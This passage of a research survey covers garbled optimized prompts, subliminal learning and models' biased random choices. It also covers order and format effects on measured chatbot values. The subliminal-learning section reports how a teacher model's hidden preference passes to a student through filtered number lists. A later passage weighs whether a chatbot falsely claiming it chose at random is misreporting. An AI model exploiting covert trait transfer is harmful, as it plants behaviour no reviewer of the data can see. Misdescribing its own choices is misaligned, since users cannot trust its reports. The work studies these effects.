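Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied ten-token strings of this kind that made a model write exactly what it had written after a natural passage. They had 208 for Pythia-6.9B, and in 73% of them they could delete at least one token without changing the output. They could almost never delete or replace the last token, which usually led into the first word of the output as naturally as in ordinary text. Some of the other tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

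Replacing one token in a garbled string sometimes changed the output to match. One string led the model to write that something was the largest city in Arizona, and replacing "Phoenix" in the string with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada". Only about 3% of replacements changed just one word of the output. In 59% of those, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The parts of a garbled string therefore contribute some of their own meaning to the output, but only loosely.

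Ordinary text behaves similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in a natural passage without changing what the model wrote next, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. Garbled prompts may therefore work because models rely on a few tokens in any text, not because the models have a secret language.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The tokens that mattered most to the model were mainly words from the original sentence, and when the researchers barred the search from using those words, the strings worked much less well. The model's internal activity resembled its activity on the ordinary passage only after the model had read the question, so the string alone did not determine how the model interpreted it.

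Whether this counts as meaning depends on the standard. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) calls an expression intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with that language's conventions. The paper is about what models write, but the same test can be applied to what they read. By that test, "aerate soil" is intelligible but the scraps around it are not. The strings transfer between models, which could suggest that models share conventions of their own, but similar associations with ordinary words, learned from much the same human text, would be enough to explain the transfer. A weaker standard requires only that a token contribute predictably to the reply, which keywords do and fillers don't.

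A model can also give similar replies to two prompts while processing them differently. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) describes a garbled template built around the word "Antarctica" that worked better than a plainly worded one at getting a small model to name a place's continent. The paper suggests that models have accidentally developed a separate pathway for such input. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that a simple classifier could tell garbled prompts from natural ones with high accuracy using a few values from the model's internal activity. Garbled prompts also contained more tokens that, like glitch tokens, were rare in the training data. However, when the researchers set the distinguishing values to zero, replies to natural prompts changed about as much as replies to garbled ones. That is some evidence against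 a pathway that only garbled text uses.

The agent description explains some of this, since a helpful person who received a note containing "aerate soil" and some nonsense might well guess the request. It explains the effect of readable but irrelevant instructions less well. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for opening instructions that never mention the task, using a filter to reject words such as "calculate" for mathematics. With Qwen3.5-27B, the instructions they found averaged 73% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 60% for the best of seven standard prompts and 68% for a program that writes prompts for each test.

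Some of the gain may come from prompts leading the model to format its answers in a way the marking software recognises. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 0.13% of arithmetic problems right when given an instruction found for a much larger model on medical exam questions. A score that low suggests the model was giving the wrong kind of answer, such as a letter, rather than calculating badly. The instructions generally transferred poorly between models and between tests.

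Batorski and colleagues also replaced the readable instructions with near-total gibberish. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy with gibberish was within three percentage points of accuracy with the readable instructions, higher in two models and lower in two. Gibberish was much less effective at steering Qwen3.5-27B to one particular answer. Readable instructions on the theme of coming first made the model choose option A for 99.7% of questions, compared with 92.2% for the plain command "Always pick the first answer" and 57% for gibberish. The theme hinted at the desired answer, so those instructions were not really irrelevant, and the model seems to have needed the hint.

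### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preference from text that never mentions that preference, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with open models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything other than numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

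Nief and colleagues credit one explanation, token entanglement, to Zur and colleagues. It starts from the token scores, zᵢ = wᵢ · h. The list h has a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, so the model can't set every score independently. Suppose that an instruction to love owls adds c times the final table's row for "owl" to h. Every score then changes:

change in zᵢ = c (wᵢ · w_owl)

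Suppose c = 2 and the product in brackets is 1 for "owl", 0.3 for "087" and −0.1 for "412" (all invented). The score of "087" rises by 0.6 and the score of "412" falls by 0.2, so "087" becomes e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely relative to "412" as before. The teacher's lists will contain slightly more 087s. A student can learn to write "087" more often by adding some of that token's row to its own h. This also raises the score of "owl", because the product of two rows is the same in either order.

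This version of the account fits the open models badly. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so it has no token for "087", yet the effect appears in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3 does have tokens for three-digit numbers, but Nief and colleagues did not find the effect in Llama 3.1. Single digits could still be entangled with animals, though having only ten of them would make it harder to distinguish an owl from a wolf.

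Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the few places in the data where the instruction given to the teacher changes which token it predicts. When they left those tokens out of the student's training, the effect disappeared.

A separate argument shows why the student should start from the same weights as the teacher, a condition usually attached to the effect. Suppose that training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from that shared starting point. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

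δ = η Jᵀ J Δ, so Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher along Δ, whatever the input is about. If Δ came from one small training step that taught the teacher to love cats, to a first approximation the student's step can't weaken that preference and will usually strengthen it. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because the difference between the outputs is no longer JΔ. The argument covers only small steps and doesn't predict the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher got its preference from training, whereas Nief and colleagues gave theirs the preference through an instruction.

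Their results limit both explanations. They trained students with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α sets the strength of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trait appeared mainly at middling ranks. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, and dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect vanished with full training, which updates all the weights. The argument from shared weights guarantees a push under full training too, but that push can evidently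 be too weak to matter over a real training run.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves at rank 32.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

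Most of the effect remained when Nief and colleagues switched on the learned addition only at the "Qwen" tokens of the prompt, and little remained when they switched it on everywhere else. Most of the effect came from the early feed-forward networks, far from the final table where Zur and colleagues place the entanglement. With an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the control tokens of the chat template. Training without a template removed the effect.

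The paper's title is stronger than its tests can support. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent transfer in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results depend on LoRA. The scoring is also crude. It only checks whether a reply contains the animal's name, and models trained to prefer wolves often said "wolverine".

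Where the transfer works, "it loves cats" is a good description of the student. It predicts the answers to 50 differently worded questions, and even their playful tone. But it doesn't explain where the trait came from. Soligo and colleagues made Gemma calmer by training it on calm replies, so a reader of the training data could have predicted the change. Someone reading the 10,000 number lists would find nothing about cats and would predict no change. The trait comes from which digits the teacher chose and how the student's weights link those digits to an animal.

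The description also applies less widely than it would to a person, who would still love wolves after being introduced by another name. The student's answers depend on whether the test prompt matches the one used in training. Treating "You are ChatGPT" as introducing a different character, who may like different animals, would allow for the differences between columns in the table but would not predict them. Someone who tested the first student without a system prompt would have seen wolves in 12.9% of answers, with little reason to expect them in half the answers once the usual prompt was back.

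## What models say about random choice and what they sample

The student model's preference for wolves showed only in how often it named them over many replies. The same is true of a chatbot's bias when someone asks it to choose at random. "Heads" is a valid reply to "Flip a fair coin", and only many replies can reveal that the chatbot almost always gives it. Yet the chatbot will correctly explain that a fair coin lands heads half the time.

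### Three numbers for one coin

The stated probability of heads is the figure a model writes when asked for it, such as 50%. The computed probability is the one the model assigns to the token "Heads" just before it answers. The observed frequency is the share of heads over many runs.

A model can correctly state that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, just as it can state other facts. The software does not copy that figure into the probabilities it samples from. Heads and tails are equally likely to be sampled only if their tokens have equal scores, and neither pretraining nor post-training requires an exact tie. If the score for heads is higher by 1.39, the model says heads 80% of the time at a temperature of 1.

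Equal probabilities for heads and tails may not be the right target. *In-context learning dynamics with random binary sequences* distinguishes matching a coin from matching the "random" flips people write down, which differ from real flips because people are bad at producing random sequences.

The computed probability and the observed frequency agree when the answer is a single token and the software samples at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. They can differ in a reasoning model, which may write "I'll go with heads" in its working before it answers. After that sentence, the computed probability of heads is close to 100%, regardless of how many runs include the sentence.

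The share of heads also depends on how many flips the model writes per reply. Ten separate requests all start from the same prompt, so a model that says heads 80% of the time will average eight heads. When the model writes ten flips in one reply, it predicts each flip from text that includes the earlier ones, so it can make up for a run of heads with some tails. It could also simply alternate heads and tails, which gives exactly five of each but involves no chance.

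### What a lopsided coin costs

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

d(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose a model describes its coin flips as fair but samples heads 80% of the time. The total variation distance between the described and sampled distributions is ½(|0.5 − 0.8| + |0.5 − 0.2|) = 0.3. Suppose the model then uses these flips to play matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the opponent wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent who always plays heads gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points a round. An opponent who believed the model's description would expect an average gain of zero from playing either side.

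The distance doesn't depend on the order of the choices. A model that strictly alternates between heads and tails has a distance of 0 from a fair coin, but an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round.

### Early experiments

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, prompted open models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculated the probability of every possible next number, then separately had the models generate ten numbers in a row. The calculated probabilities came closer to an even spread than the numbers generated in a row did. The two results are not fully comparable, because the numbers generated in a row used a lower temperature and a penalty on repetition. Larger models and more examples in the prompt reduced the error.

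In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Van Koevering and Kleinberg prompted six models for single coin flips and for runs of 20. Llama 3 returned heads in all 660 single flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, GPT-4 returned heads 89% of the time and Qwen 81%.

The longer replies looked more balanced but followed a pattern. Eight fair flips contain 3.5 switches between heads and tails on average, but most of the models produced about 5, even at high temperatures. An opponent who always bet on a switch would gain about 5/7 − 2/7 = 0.43 points a round. Llama 3 began 97.4% of its sequences with the same four flips (heads, tails, heads, heads), so its replies could resemble one another even when each looked mixed.

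Spacing also affected how often Llama 3 switched between heads and tails. It switched on 65% of flips when it put spaces between the letters and on 38% when it ran them together. An assistant trying to flip a fair coin would have no reason to switch less often because of the spacing, so this is an abstraction leak. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found almost no coin-flip sequences in large collections of web text, which counts against the idea that the models had memorised them.

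Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared ways of getting a distribution out of a model. They first told models how often a biased coin landed heads. The probabilities the models computed for the next flip were badly off, even though the prompt contained the answer. The models came much closer when they stated the odds or wrote 30 flips in a row. The researchers then asked models to predict how groups of people, such as Democrats or Republicans, would answer survey questions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers (lower is better).

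| Model | States the percentages | Writes 30 sample answers | Computed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Assuming that people split equally among the options would give an error of 0.363, lower than every figure in the last column. Across five models, errors were 9% to 44% larger when the model wrote sample answers than when it stated the percentages. Part of that gap is due to chance, since even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Chance can't explain the errors in the last column, because those figures use computed probabilities and involve no sampling.

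### Newer models

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard probability distributions. Each model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, then one number in each of 1,000 separate replies. When the numbers were all in one reply, the best model passed the statistical tests on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. When each number was in a separate reply, ten of the eleven models passed on none.

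With 1,000 numbers, these tests can detect small faults, but many of the faults were large. When the target was an even spread between 0 and 1, the average gap from it (the Wasserstein distance) rose from about 0.01 for numbers given in a single reply to about 0.15 for numbers given in separate replies. Always answering 0.5 would give a distance of 0.25. On a coin that should give 1 seven times out of ten, eight models missed the frequency by 0.27 to 0.32, about the same error as always answering 1.

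These results reverse Renda and colleagues' finding that single draws worked better. The models they tested were small and tended to fall into one pattern as a reply went on, and their prompts could include up to ten example numbers. Newer models can keep a long list balanced, but without examples or earlier answers they default to their most common answers.

The gap between describing and sampling also appears in survey-like tasks. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found on nine tasks that most general-purpose models described a population's answers more accurately than they reproduced them in repeated replies. By contrast, Centaur-70B, a model built to predict human behaviour, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

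In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit them, and repeated the request 1,024 times. The models could work out that choosing evenly was best, but they didn't do it. If the choices were even, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. By always attacking the server the model inspected least, an attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

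### Does post-training explain the gap?

One objection is that post-training narrows a model's choices because it rewards replies that people like, and "heads" is a fine reply to a request for a coin flip. If so, the bias toward heads is a side effect of training an assistant and isn't evidence of anything deeper about what models know of themselves.

There is good evidence for the narrowing. Gu and colleagues asked open models for a random digit, with written reasoning switched off, and measured the probabilities of the first token. An even choice would give each digit 10%. Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit, and OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on the digit 3. In each of their base models, the most likely digit had less than 14%. Renda and colleagues had also found that a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions had larger errors than the original. Anthropic's coin-toss experiment fits this, since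 only the post-trained model favoured one outcome.

But the base models were not fair either. Their least likely digit had a probability of 5% or 6%, and 1,024 digits drawn from their distributions would still fail Gu and colleagues' test by a wide margin. Narrowing also doesn't explain which option a model favours. When the researchers listed five commands as left, right, up, down and fire, a model favoured "up", but when they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it favoured "left" and "right". A higher temperature should widen a distribution that is merely too narrow, but the models still failed at every temperature up to 10, and at the highest settings they often failed to write a readable answer.

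The reply explains where much of the gap came from, but it doesn't change the more important conclusion that models' descriptions don't come from observing their own odds. Post-training changed the odds of each digit a great deal, yet post-trained models still describe a uniform choice correctly. Further training can bring sampling closer to a target. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained models to match how people answer surveys, and the match carried over to new questions in the same domain, but the training sometimes damaged other abilities, such as creative writing.

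### Ways to let a model randomise

The simplest remedy is to have the model state the probabilities and let ordinary software draw from them, as Meister and colleagues suggest. A user can also put a random number in the prompt. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the number is 0.639 and the options are seven colours. The model multiplies 0.639 by 7 to get 4.47, rounds down to 4 and, counting from zero, picks purple, the fifth colour. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed the statistical tests for both equally likely options and the bell curve.

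Letting the model write code does not always make its random choices reliable. Gemini models wrote a correct call to Python's random-number function but kept getting the same few results, probably because each run started the generator from the same seed. The results became reliable only when the prompt told the models to set a different seed each time, for example from the clock, and not every model did so.

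*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a method for random choice that needs no outside help. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. The models often added up the characters' numeric codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options. With two options, an odd total might mean heads and an even total tails.

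This works because the characters' biases mostly cancel out. Suppose each character has an odd code 80% of the time, independently of the others. For two options, the distance from a fair coin after n characters is

d = ½ × (2 × 0.3)ⁿ

One character gives 0.3, the same as the biased coin above. Ten characters give about 0.003, which would cut the opponent's gain at matching pennies from 0.6 to 0.006 points a round. The characters a model writes depend on the ones before them, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable calculation still gives nearly even results if no character is ever too predictable.

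Five models made choices with given odds, in ten batches of 100 replies. Error here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000. For a coin meant to land tails 70% of the time, GPT-4o's error without the string was 117, exactly what a model would get by saying tails in all 1,000 replies. The string reduced GPT-4o's error to 10 and DeepSeek-R1's from 70 to 1.5, while an ordinary random-number generator had an error of 1.9. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even with the string and did worse when simply told to choose randomly.

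Gu and colleagues found that asking a model to invent its own seed did not work, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference is probably how much randomness the model writes down. A seed is a single number, so a model that picks some numbers more often will also pick some seeds more often, and the generator always turns a given seed into the same answer. With a long string, chance can affect the result at many more points, provided the model uses all of it. This explanation fits a failure that Misaki and Akiba describe in another model, QwQ-32B, which tended to start its strings the same way and used only the first character.

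### "I chose at random"

Suppose a chatbot picks heads and, when the user asks why, replies that it chose at random. Calling this a lie implies that the chatbot believed it had not chosen at random. The written reasoning that Gu and colleagues examined gives no sign of such a belief, since the models described the target distribution well and then failed to follow it. A model guarding servers also has no reason to deceive anyone by leaving one unprotected.

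The mismatch could be an honest error, like that of a person who always calls heads but thinks they vary their calls. That person would change their calls if shown the record. Gu and colleagues did something similar by including all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier picks in the prompt. Its digits became reasonably even, though it tended to avoid repeating recent ones. To that extent the agent description works, because the relevant information changed the behaviour sensibly. In separate conversations, however, the model has no record of its earlier picks.

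The sentence is best read as describing a process the character has no access to. The software draws the token outside the model, and the model receives only the result. At a temperature of 1, the sentence is true in the sense that chance did decide, with odds of 80 to 20, but false in the sense the user is likely to understand, that heads and tails were equally likely. In principle, a model might learn to report its own odds, because attention heads can read what the model computed at earlier positions. These experiments did not test whether any model does.

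What chatbots say about their coin flips seems to depend more on how they learned to talk than on how they choose. In Van Koevering and Kleinberg's experiment, OpenAI's models often stated that they were not random-number generators, yet mostly answered heads. Llama claimed at least once to be using such a generator, though the experiment didn't give it one. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reproduces DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text as it picks a number from 1 to 100. The text goes through more than 30 candidates and considers counting on its fingers or using the page number of a book it is reading. A person might choose in these ways, just as a person might add by carrying the 1, as Claude described doing.

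The string method makes such an account easier to check. If the chatbot shows its string and says the character codes add up to an odd number, a reader can repeat the sum and see whether the result should be heads. The reader still can't tell from one reply whether the chatbot writes the same few strings every time.

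## How prompt format and answer order affect measured traits and values

Researchers measure chatbots' personalities and values by having a model choose from a short list many times and counting its choices. They then report that the model is agreeable, leans left, or cares more about some people than others. The same method could show that a chatbot nearly always calls heads, which we would call a bias rather than a value. Because the researchers' reports describe a character or an agent, they should hold when the same question is laid out differently.

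### From answers to scores

The oldest method uses questionnaires from psychology. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about five traits, and the person or model rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Is talkative" counts towards extraversion and "tends to be quiet" counts against it, so the scorer subtracts the second rating from 6 before averaging. A model that answers 5 to both gets 5 and 1, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. If a model gives every statement the same answer, its score is always 3, provided that as many statements count against the trait as towards it.

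Political questionnaires work similarly. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian.

A newer method asks for choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these as options A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply with the letter only. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Each utility varies around an average μ with variance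 σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if one set of utilities also predicts choices that they left out of the estimate.

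All three methods assume that the score depends on what the options mean, and not on their order, the letters or numbers beside them, or the chat template. But labels around a question were enough to change Llama's answer to whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, which has only one right answer, so there is little reason to expect its opinions to be steadier.

### Questionnaires in different formats

By 2023, researchers were checking whether models' questionnaire answers stayed consistent when they added spaces and line breaks, swapped the order of the prompt or negated statements. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) found that answers varied greatly with the prompt, though the models it tested, other than OpenAI's, had at most 13 billion parameters.

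*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models respond to the Political Compass Test with and without pressure to pick one of its four answers. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had given models the test used prompts that applied such pressure. Without it, four of the ten models tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant failed to give one for about a quarter of the propositions. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies examined, the model stressed that it could not hold opinions. Adding a plea such as "or I will lose my job" drew more answers from one version of GPT-3.5 but made the Llama 2 models stop answering.

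Two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, answered often enough for further tests. Röttger and colleagues reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". For each model, the largest gap between results from two wordings was wider than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under some wordings and disagreed under others.

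They then had the models write freely, for instance as a blogger giving an opinion on the proposition, and told them to take a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in its own prose. Mistral did so on 23, and neither model switched the other way. Because every switch was in the same direction, part of the change probably comes from a general tendency to agree with a multiple-choice proposition or to argue against one in an essay. The change in format still moved the models' apparent politics, mostly towards the right and the libertarian side.

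These models date from 2023, but larger, slightly newer ones behaved similarly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They varied whether 1 meant "very important" or "not at all important" and, separately, whether the model had to give only the number or the full text of its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 15 countries' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a finding that a model's values resemble France's, for example, could easily change with the numbering.

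Khan and colleagues also asked the models to rate pairs of job application letters, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking for written reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did giving the model the role of a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager. These changes are weaker evidence of a leak than the effect of reversing the scale, since a career coach may reasonably look for different things from a hiring manager, and writing out reasons gives a model more text to base its rating on.

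The largest study of personality questionnaires, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues), collected over two million responses from more than two dozen models, using 250 random question orders and 100 rewordings. Most of the tests used a temperature of 0, so differences between orders did not come from random sampling. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Replacing human-specific statements, such as "Is depressed, blue", with ones that suit a chatbot did not reduce the variation.

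If a model answers 4 under 90% of the question orders and 5 under the other 10%, the standard deviation is 0.3, which is noticeable on a single question. But a trait score in the Big Five Inventory averages about nine questions, and if their variations were independent, the standard deviation of the score would be only about 0.1. They may well not be independent, because Tosato and colleagues asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, where the model could read its earlier answers. Reordering makes a difference only in that set-up, so some of the variation may come from the model keeping its answers consistent with its earliest ones. This variation is less clearly an abstraction leak than the effect of reversing the scale.

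### Separating preference from position

When a model chooses between two options, the usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average. It is also possible to estimate how much position matters. Suppose a model picks X over Y 90% of the time when X comes first and 30% of the time when X comes second. The logit of a probability P is log(P / (1 − P)), which for two tokens at a temperature of 1 is the gap between their scores. A simple account says that this gap has a part u that comes from preferring X and a part b that comes from being listed first:

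logit P = u + b when X is first
logit P = u − b when X is second

Here logit 0.9 = 2.20 and logit 0.3 = −0.85. Half their sum gives the preference term, u = 0.68, and half their difference gives the position term, b = 1.52. Position outweighs preference, so the model usually picks whichever option comes first. Setting b to zero removes the order effect and gives a preference for X of about 66%, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives 60%.

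The gap between the two figures can be much wider. All three invented models in the table pick X 60% of the time on average.

| X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Plain average | u | b | Order-free preference for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.68 | 1.52 | 66% |
| 99% | 21% | 60% | 1.64 | 2.96 | 84% |

A plain average across option orders makes a preference look weaker when position has a strong effect. The average is still the right figure for predicting choices when the options come in random order, while the order-free figure estimates what the model would choose if position had no effect. The leak is sizeable for the second model, where knowing the order removes about 0.30 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about its choice.

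The order-free figure is hard to estimate when answers are nearly unanimous. If the third model chose X 98% of the time instead of 99%, its order-free preference would drop from 84% to 78%, and ten answers per order are too few to tell 98% from 99%. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) studies how much models would pay for features such as a room with a view. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, which makes the logits infinite and u undefined. The paper accordingly treats that model's trade-offs as uninterpretable.

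Temperature also affects the measured preference. At a temperature of 0, the second model in the table would always choose the first option, because 90% is above one half and 30% is below it. Averaging the two orders would then give 50%, and a researcher would miss the model's moderate preference.

The first option is usually also labelled "A", so b mixes the effects of position and label. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews the dispute over which matters more. It cites an experiment that moved the labels between positions and found that the label had the stronger influence, and another study in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the order of the options was random. A researcher could estimate the two effects separately by printing option B above option A in half of the prompts. The distinction affects the remedy, because shuffling the options under fixed letters balances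 out a preference for "A" over many prompts but does not remove it from individual answers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) also reports a bias related to alphabetical order, and finds that the wording of the prompt can strengthen or weaken such biases.

The direction of the bias also varies. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which measures how far models shift towards a user's opinion, found mostly small effects of order and labels, except in GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the first-listed option by up to 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely, and the last-listed option by up to 23.3 points in a yes/no format. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a test of how much weight someone gives to other people's payoffs. Reversing the options lowered the average scores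 of GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma 4 31B and raised that of GPT-5.4. A correction estimated on one model or format can therefore increase the bias in another, whereas asking in both orders works without knowing the direction.

Changing the order of the answers can reverse a conclusion about a model's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), models trained on different mixtures of opinion texts stated how far they agreed with various positions. Reversing the order of the answers while keeping the labels in place usually changed the direction of the mixture's effect on measured agreement. If training had only taught the models an opinion, the effect should have kept its direction. The change is what we would expect if training had partly made them favour a label or a place in the list. Changing the labels or the order also affected the scores more than rewording the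 question did.

### Does always choosing "A" mean "no preference"?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects more favourably. They accept that even the strongest models they tested sometimes choose the same letter in both orders. For pairs where GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They argue that this is a learned way of expressing indifference, in which a model that has no preference but must reply with a letter settles on one instead of alternating.

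In one example, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, and answers "A" whichever order the options appear in. It takes the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car when the sum is $1,000. It sticks to "A" only when the two options are roughly equal in value. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 choice, and across many models this made the estimated utilities markedly better at predicting choices not used in the estimate.

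The paper's other evidence also suggests that the models do more than pick letters. If a model chose by tossing a coin, three outcomes would form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were cycles. Larger models were also more decisive, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices more accurately. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes in much the same order across seven languages, and when the prompts had typing errors, rewordings, different labels such as "Red" and "Blue", or long stretches of software logs before the question. Linear probes could recover approximate utilities from the internal activity of open models.

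*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) fits this pattern, although it tests classification rather than values. Models sorted texts, such as customers' messages to a bank, into one of 20 categories. Changing the order of the categories mostly affected which one a model chose from the few it already ranked highest.

But a constant pull towards one position would produce the same pattern even if the model hadn't learned to express indifference this way. In the two-part account above, position decides the answer whenever u is smaller than b. The pull would therefore affect the answers for a car and $3,000, where u is near zero, but not at $10,000, where u is large. Averaging would also improve the predictions, because it cancels much of any pull that is equally strong in both orders. *Utility Engineering* shows that order effects leave strong preferences intact, but not that a model which always says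 "A" is indifferent. The second model in the table, for example, prefers X but would always choose the first option at a temperature of 0.

Varying the sum of money in small steps could separate the two readings. Someone exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car, whichever option is listed first. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" in both orders at every sum from $2,000 to $7,000, indifference would be a poor description, since the model presumably prefers $7,000 to $2,000. Such a wide range could also mean that the model has no settled way to rank cash against cars, which decision theorists call a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues published results for only three sums.

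A more direct approach would measure b from the computed probabilities, including on pairs where the preference is clear. If choosing "A" is a way to express indifference, b should shrink to zero as u grows, but if position has a constant effect, b should stay about the same and only stop changing the answer. This requires access to the probabilities, which open models provide.

A third test is to offer a neutral answer. If a model that always says "A" for some pairs is indifferent between the options, it should choose the neutral answer for those pairs and keep its choice for the others. Khan and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on the most widely reported claim in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the 11 countries from that analysis, in both orders. With four possible answers and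 no neutral one, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that for every pair.

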